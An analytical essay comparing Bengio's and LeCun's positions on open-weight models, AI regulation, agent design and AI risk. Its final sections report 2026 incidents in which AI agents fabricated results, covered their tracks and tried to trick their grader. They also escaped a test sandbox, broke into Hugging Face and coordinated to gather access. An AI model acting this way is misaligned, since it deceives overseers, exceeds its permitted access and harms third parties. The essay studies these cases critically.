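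LeCun's argument about power is better, and Bengio accepts much of it. In his December statement, Bengio warned that a single closed system far ahead of the rest could leave democracy defenceless if an authoritarian government seized the system or people lost control of it. He proposed several publicly funded nonprofit laboratories in different democracies, which would share information and help defend against any system that went rogue. This would avoid a monopoly without giving everyone the most capable models. But it requires governments to fund the laboratories and cooperate, whereas anyone can download an open model today.

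### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open model is the risk it adds to what attackers can already do. If a search engine or an older model would give an attacker the same help, releasing the model adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming. LeCun (2023) endorsed this kind of reasoning in July, when he shared a remark by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Narayanan said that the hard part for bad actors is distributing misinformation and persuading people, not generating it, and that AI had not made those steps easier.

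This is a good answer on misinformation, but other attacks have different bottlenecks. Someone who wants to make a bioweapon may lack the expertise, and Bengio argued in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), also from July, that AI lowers this barrier.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of ten successive open models raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous one. Each developer could truthfully say that its release added almost nothing, but together the releases would have added ten points.

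### When defenders outweigh attackers

LeCun had argued around the time of the Munk Debate that well-meaning people far outnumber bad actors. Outnumbering them may not be enough if a single successful attack is catastrophic. If *n* attackers act independently and each has a chance *p* of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The numbers below are illustrative.

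| Attackers | Each attacker's chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If a release raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 63%. Defenders can also use the model to make each attack less likely to work. But halving each attacker's chance of success only lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 39%. To get it back to 1%, defenders would have to cut each attacker's chance a hundredfold.

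Defenders can sometimes stop attackers in cybersecurity, even when they are outnumbered. One programmer who finds a flaw can write a patch that stops anyone from using it against people who install the patch. Most successful attacks also do limited damage, so defenders can learn from them. An engineered virus is much harder to defend against, because it spreads during the months people need to develop and distribute a vaccine. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for software than for biology.

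### What they told the Senate

Bengio and LeCun were closer in their Senate testimony than on social media. In July 2023 Bengio proposed that only licensed people and organisations have access to the code and weights of models above a critical threshold of ability. He saw that licences could entrench a few corporations, so he wanted a substantial fraction of licence holders to have a duty to spread the benefits. He also wanted safety research to be open to everyone. At the hearing he asked the government to define which future releases needed careful evaluation beforehand, according to Senator Blumenthal's office.

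LeCun told senators two months later that openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". He welcomed working with regulators on transparency and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He did not say which models should stay closed, or whether his reason was safety or business. Both men supported opening some models but not all, but only Bengio proposed a threshold and someone other than the developer to enforce it.

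### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate safety measures. It covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, VentureBeat reported. Bengio supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and stressed that developers would not need a licence or a government agency's permission. Bengio had asked for both requirements in 2023, so the bill did much less than he wanted.

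In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), a Fortune article that the office of the bill's sponsor helped to place, Bengio wrote that he did not see open source as good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, "but now the model is released and we can never go back". He also defended the bill's treatment of open models, because it would require developers to be able to shut down only the models still under their control.

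The bill's author made another concession to open developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024): anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model (training it further) would take over responsibility for the result. But the original developer still had to consider cheaper changes, and removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost only a few hundred dollars. The bill would therefore have been harder to satisfy for a very capable open model than for a closed one. Bengio acknowledged that compliance for such models would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise".

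LeCun sided with the bill's critics. In September 2024 he wrote on X that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported. He was responding to Hinton's endorsement of a letter by more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, and he blamed their inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". He was making a forecast about AI rather than objecting to the bill's terms, and the rapid progress since then counts against that forecast.

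Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, while Aguirre (2024) complained of the companies' "furious lobbying" against the bill in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*.

That lobbying fits poorly with LeCun's account of who benefits from talk of extinction. He had written in March that some of those lobbying against open source were invoking "the fantasy of existential risk" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). If the leading companies wanted safety rules that would hurt open competitors, SB 1047 was a chance to get them. Yet OpenAI argued that the federal government, not a state, should deal with such risks. Anthropic at first opposed the bill, and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" only after amendments. Both companies may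 have hoped for a law that suited them better, but they did not seem eager for regulation.

### DeepSeek and after

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model comparable to one of OpenAI's best. LeCun wrote that this showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, not China overtaking the United States. Bengio told the Guardian that the result would be a closer race, in which companies might pay less attention to safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic released much better closed models within months, which made LeCun's reading look premature.

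The length of that lead matters for safety as well as business. While closed models are ahead, their makers can watch for misuse of the most capable systems, and defenders have time to find and fix flaws before an open model can exploit them.

A short lead also makes the monopoly LeCun fears less likely, because people have a good alternative to the closed models. But the length of the lead does not show how much harm attackers will do with that alternative, which is the question of marginal risk.

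R1 came from China, which is a problem for both men's arguments. An American law could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing it, so Bengio's restrictions would need the international agreements he has called for since 2023. LeCun had told senators that open sourcing would help ensure that the foundational models were American and reflected American values.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 recognises the benefits of open weights for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also repeats the concerns Bengio raised in 2023: nobody can recall the models, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to prevent and trace. Bengio chairs the report, so it is not independent confirmation of his view, though it had many other authors.

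LeCun has become more insistent since leaving Meta. At the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, he called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes "very widely overstated", according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He called limiting access to AI for security reasons "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison suits a model that only passes on knowledge, but AI can also write and test the code for an attack.

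LeCun also promoted Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues from the AI Alliance, a nonprofit. Participants around the world would train a shared open model on their own computers and exchange only its parameters, so that each country or university could keep its data. They could then adapt the model to their own languages and values. He said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important role in such a plan, but "that didn't quite fly".

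## Goals, agents and the AI incidents of 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and LeCun argued on Facebook about whether AI systems should have goals. Remarks by Bengio at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi set off the exchange. LeCun objected that a system can't do anything useful without an objective, and that LLMs are unsafe because they have none. Bengio answered that he opposes hidden, uncontrolled goals, and that people can still build an agent from a predictor that has no goals.

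Part of the disagreement is over the word "objective". Scientist AI has an objective during training, which is to get its probabilities right, but LeCun meant an objective that a system pursues while it runs. Even in that sense, he overstated the need for one, since a weather model makes useful forecasts without pursuing any objective for the weather. But a system that drives a car or books a flight does need an objective, and Bengio's answer allows for that.

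Bengio and LeCun agree that LLMs are unsafe, but for almost opposite reasons. LeCun objects that nothing forces an LLM's answer as a whole to meet a goal or obey a rule. Bengio objects that LLMs pick up goals in training that nobody chose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this "implicit agency".

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

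LeCun described his design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system has a world model, which predicts what would follow from each action it might take. A cost module scores the predicted results, and the system picks the actions with the lowest total. In its simplest form:

total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost is high if the job would remain undone, and the guardrail cost is high if something dangerous would happen. Suppose a delivery robot can arrive in 4 minutes by driving through a crowd or in 9 by going round it. If each minute adds 1 to the task cost and a predicted collision carries a guardrail cost of 50, the totals are 54 and 9, so the robot goes round.

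This is better than the penalty in the coffee-robot example because the cost applies to results rather than particular actions. A high cost for "nobody can switch the robot off" would rule out locking the door to the switch and any other action with the same result.

Somebody still has to write a function that recognises such results, and Byrnes argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun had not shown how. LeCun's 2022 paper puts the agent's basic drives in a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module, which measures the agent's "discomfort" and cannot change through learning. LeCun suggested that the drives might include hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. He also suggested something like empathy, so that joy in nearby humans would lower the cost and their pain would raise it.

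Byrnes thought the selfish drives would lead directly to instrumental goals. A robot built to avoid a low battery has a reason to take control of its power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list would not help much, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell cause the same problem.

Empathy is harder still, because nobody knows how to write it down. Byrnes guessed that engineers would ask people to rate video frames by how happy the humans in them looked, train a neural network on the ratings and then freeze it. A robot could get an excellent score from that network by keeping people on heroin drips, or by making films with odd textures that happen to produce high scores. A planner searches for whatever scores best, so a better planner will find more of the network's mistakes. Bengio had raised a similar worry in 2019 about models trained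 to act as judges.

LeCun's defenders can reply that his cost module works on the world model's description of a situation, so a strange texture in a film should not fool it so easily. A forum post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the design that might meet Byrnes's objections. Defenders can also fairly say that a position paper need not contain finished parts, but Byrnes anticipated this reply. He compared the paper to a plan for engineering an intelligent new species that spent only a few sentences on whether the species would care about people.

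Simple guardrails don't need a theory of empathy. The 2022 paper also mentions a large penalty for wielding dangerous tools, a rule engineers could probably write for a kitchen robot. Byrnes's objection matters most for harms that are hard to specify, such as deceiving someone in an email. LeCun's design is therefore more convincing for household robots than for the superhuman AI that he and Bengio are arguing about.

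### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system that explains and predicts but does not act. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. The system keeps many theories at once, gives each a probability and averages their predictions:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

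The numbers below are illustrative. Two theories disagree about how dangerous an action is.

| | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Theory B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Average over both | | | 0.0309 |

If the guardrail's limit is 0.01, it blocks the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would put the risk at 0.001 and allow the action. But if the guardrail gave Theory B a probability below about 3%, the average would fall below the limit and the guardrail would allow the action too.

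A company racing its competitors would also be tempted to raise the limit, because by the system's own estimate, nine in ten blocked actions would have been almost harmless.

Bengio and his colleagues try to keep goals out of Scientist AI in two ways, the first of which is to change how it treats its training data. An LLM learns to imitate what people write, including what they write about wanting things. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as a record that somebody made a claim. If a character in a novel begs not to die, the system would have to explain why someone wrote that, and would not learn to talk the same way.

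The other measure is never to reward a prediction during training for its effects on the world. Otherwise, a system rewarded for accurate election forecasts might learn to publish forecasts that sway the election and so come true. The 2025 paper also proposes, as an extra precaution, asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reasoned that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many answers, and that nothing in the training pushes it to do so. For example, if a disaster required 20 wrong answers, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong in the necessary direction, the chance of all 20 would be one in 100 billion billion.

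The argument depends on the errors being unrelated. A gap in the data could make all 20 answers wrong at once. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it compares the predictor with what the data support, not with the truth. The proof also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible predictors, which the paper argues for at length but does not prove.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

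The obvious objection to Scientist AI is that other people can turn it into an agent with a short program. The program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one and repeat. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor still would not.

Bengio accepts this and even counts on it. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. The goal would be written in ordinary code that people can read, and the predictor would veto any action too likely to cause harm. This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, but it doesn't help against someone who wants to cause harm and deletes the veto. The 2026 paper explicitly excludes misuse from its guarantee, so Bengio would still need the access controls he argued for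 in 2023.

With an action-picking program attached, Scientist AI looks a lot like LeCun's design, since both predict the results of actions and choose among them within safety limits. But LeCun's formula adds the task and guardrail terms together, so a sufficiently important task could outweigh a guardrail unless engineers give the guardrail enough weight. Bengio's limit on harm applies however important the task is.

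The larger difference is in how harm is judged. LeCun needs people to specify what counts as harm, whereas Bengio wants a system to estimate it from everything people have written and observed, by answering plain questions such as whether an action will injure anyone. If Bengio's predictor worked, it could supply the part that Byrnes found missing from LeCun's design.

Neither design has reached that point. LeCun's new company is building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). World models are half of his design, and his October study with Balestriero gives some evidence that they can learn well from little data. But better prediction does not show whether guardrail costs would restrain a very capable planner.

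Bengio's side has more theory and less of a working system. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. But the July paper gives only requirements, not a finished method, for the step that sorts claims from facts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions, and that agents built on the predictor are still being researched.

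### Two explanations of the incidents

Companies have been giving LLM agents more freedom. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents had fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and information for the report. In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

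Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that AI agents had acted "against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He had explained why twelve days earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). In his account, developers first train a model to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so the model reproduces patterns that reflect those goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the model behaves as if it were still seeking rewards.

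Bengio then reasoned about instrumental goals much as Russell had in 2019, but added cooperation as another such goal, since it helps when several agents have similar goals. He presented these ideas as hypotheses, and said that describing agents as "trying" to do something was shorthand that implied nothing about consciousness. If he is right, the misbehaviour could get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

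LeCun told Forlini in October that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents. He said the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

### What the investigations found

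These explanations are partly compatible, since an agent with harmful tendencies can also be running in a poorly secured sandbox. But if LeCun is right, better containment and clearer instructions should be enough, whereas if Bengio is right, they would only hold back a tendency that training keeps producing.

Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other was Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table lists what would help decide between Bengio's and LeCun's views, and what is known.

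| Possible finding | Whose explanation it would favour | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's instructions called for what the agents did | LeCun's | OpenAI says no human directed it, but has not published the exact instructions |
| Normal safeguards would have prevented most of it | LeCun's | Yes, according to OpenAI's later tests |
| The agents recognised that they were exceeding their task | Bengio's | Yes, in many cases |
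| Training had rewarded similar behaviour | Bengio's | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Agents from other companies also misbehave | Bengio's | Yes, in METR's May report |

LeCun is right that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, since the test was to find and exploit flaws in software. But Hugging Face was not part of the test, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in even though they realised the activity was out of scope and unethical. A few refused. The agents were also trying to trick the program they thought would mark their work, which is hard to describe as following instructions.

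Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that companies can use the test's standard instructions or write their own, and that OpenAI had not disclosed what it used. If the prompt told the agents to succeed by any means, LeCun's explanation would look much more plausible.

His argument about containment is strong. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses for the public. Staff saw warning signs in late May, but nobody understood what they meant. The company's monitoring system was not running on the test. OpenAI says it would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, using the public version's instructions and surrounding software cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a factor of 100.

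Even if the safeguards reduced misbehavior a hundredfold, some agents would still misbehave because companies run so many. If one agent in 100 would misbehave without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them, a test with 50,000 agents would still include about five that misbehaved. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. To contain a more capable agent, developers would have to find such flaws before the agent does.

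OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. The training reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own task and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This is a clear example of instrumental goals, which LeCun said in 2019 were much weaker drives than hardwired objectives.

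This evidence supports the trial-and-error half of Bengio's explanation better than the imitation half, which neither investigation tested. However, Wijk and colleagues found agents that gave up their own chance of passing to get information for others, which hints at something besides reward-seeking. Imitation of human teamwork might explain this, as might training in which agents work together. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began in such training.

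The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI. The independent investigators spent six days at the company and looked mostly at one week in July, so the earlier training was outside their scope. OpenAI has no obvious reason to invent a flaw in its own training, but outsiders have not checked how much the flaw mattered.

Overall, the reports support LeCun's view of how OpenAI could have prevented this incident and Bengio's view of why the agents attempted it. If leading laboratories cannot build a decent sandbox, as LeCun now says, he needs another basis for his optimism, which has depended since 2019 on developers being careful.

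LeCun could reply that these are LLMs, which he never considered safe, and that his own design would do better. He may turn out to be right, but that does not make the systems companies run today any safer.

### Extinction risk

The incidents have not brought the two men closer on the risk of extinction. LeCun told Forlini in October that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and described the warnings from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In May, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he had called fears of extinction wrong and also "extremely destructive", because he said they were harming teenagers' mental health.

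LeCun may also think superhuman AI is further away than he thought in 2023. When asked at the Delhi summit whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

Bengio thinks there may be much less time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity with extinction within 10 years. The Hugging Face incident is limited evidence for his warning. Agents escaped control for a while and coordinated an attack, but they did it to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped them.

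Bengio told Fortune that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but that he now believes Scientist AI offers a way. He has much less faith that the leading companies will adopt it. He told the Security Council that they had no convincing technical solution and were using their race with one another as a reason to carry on. In his October letter, he urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave those companies.
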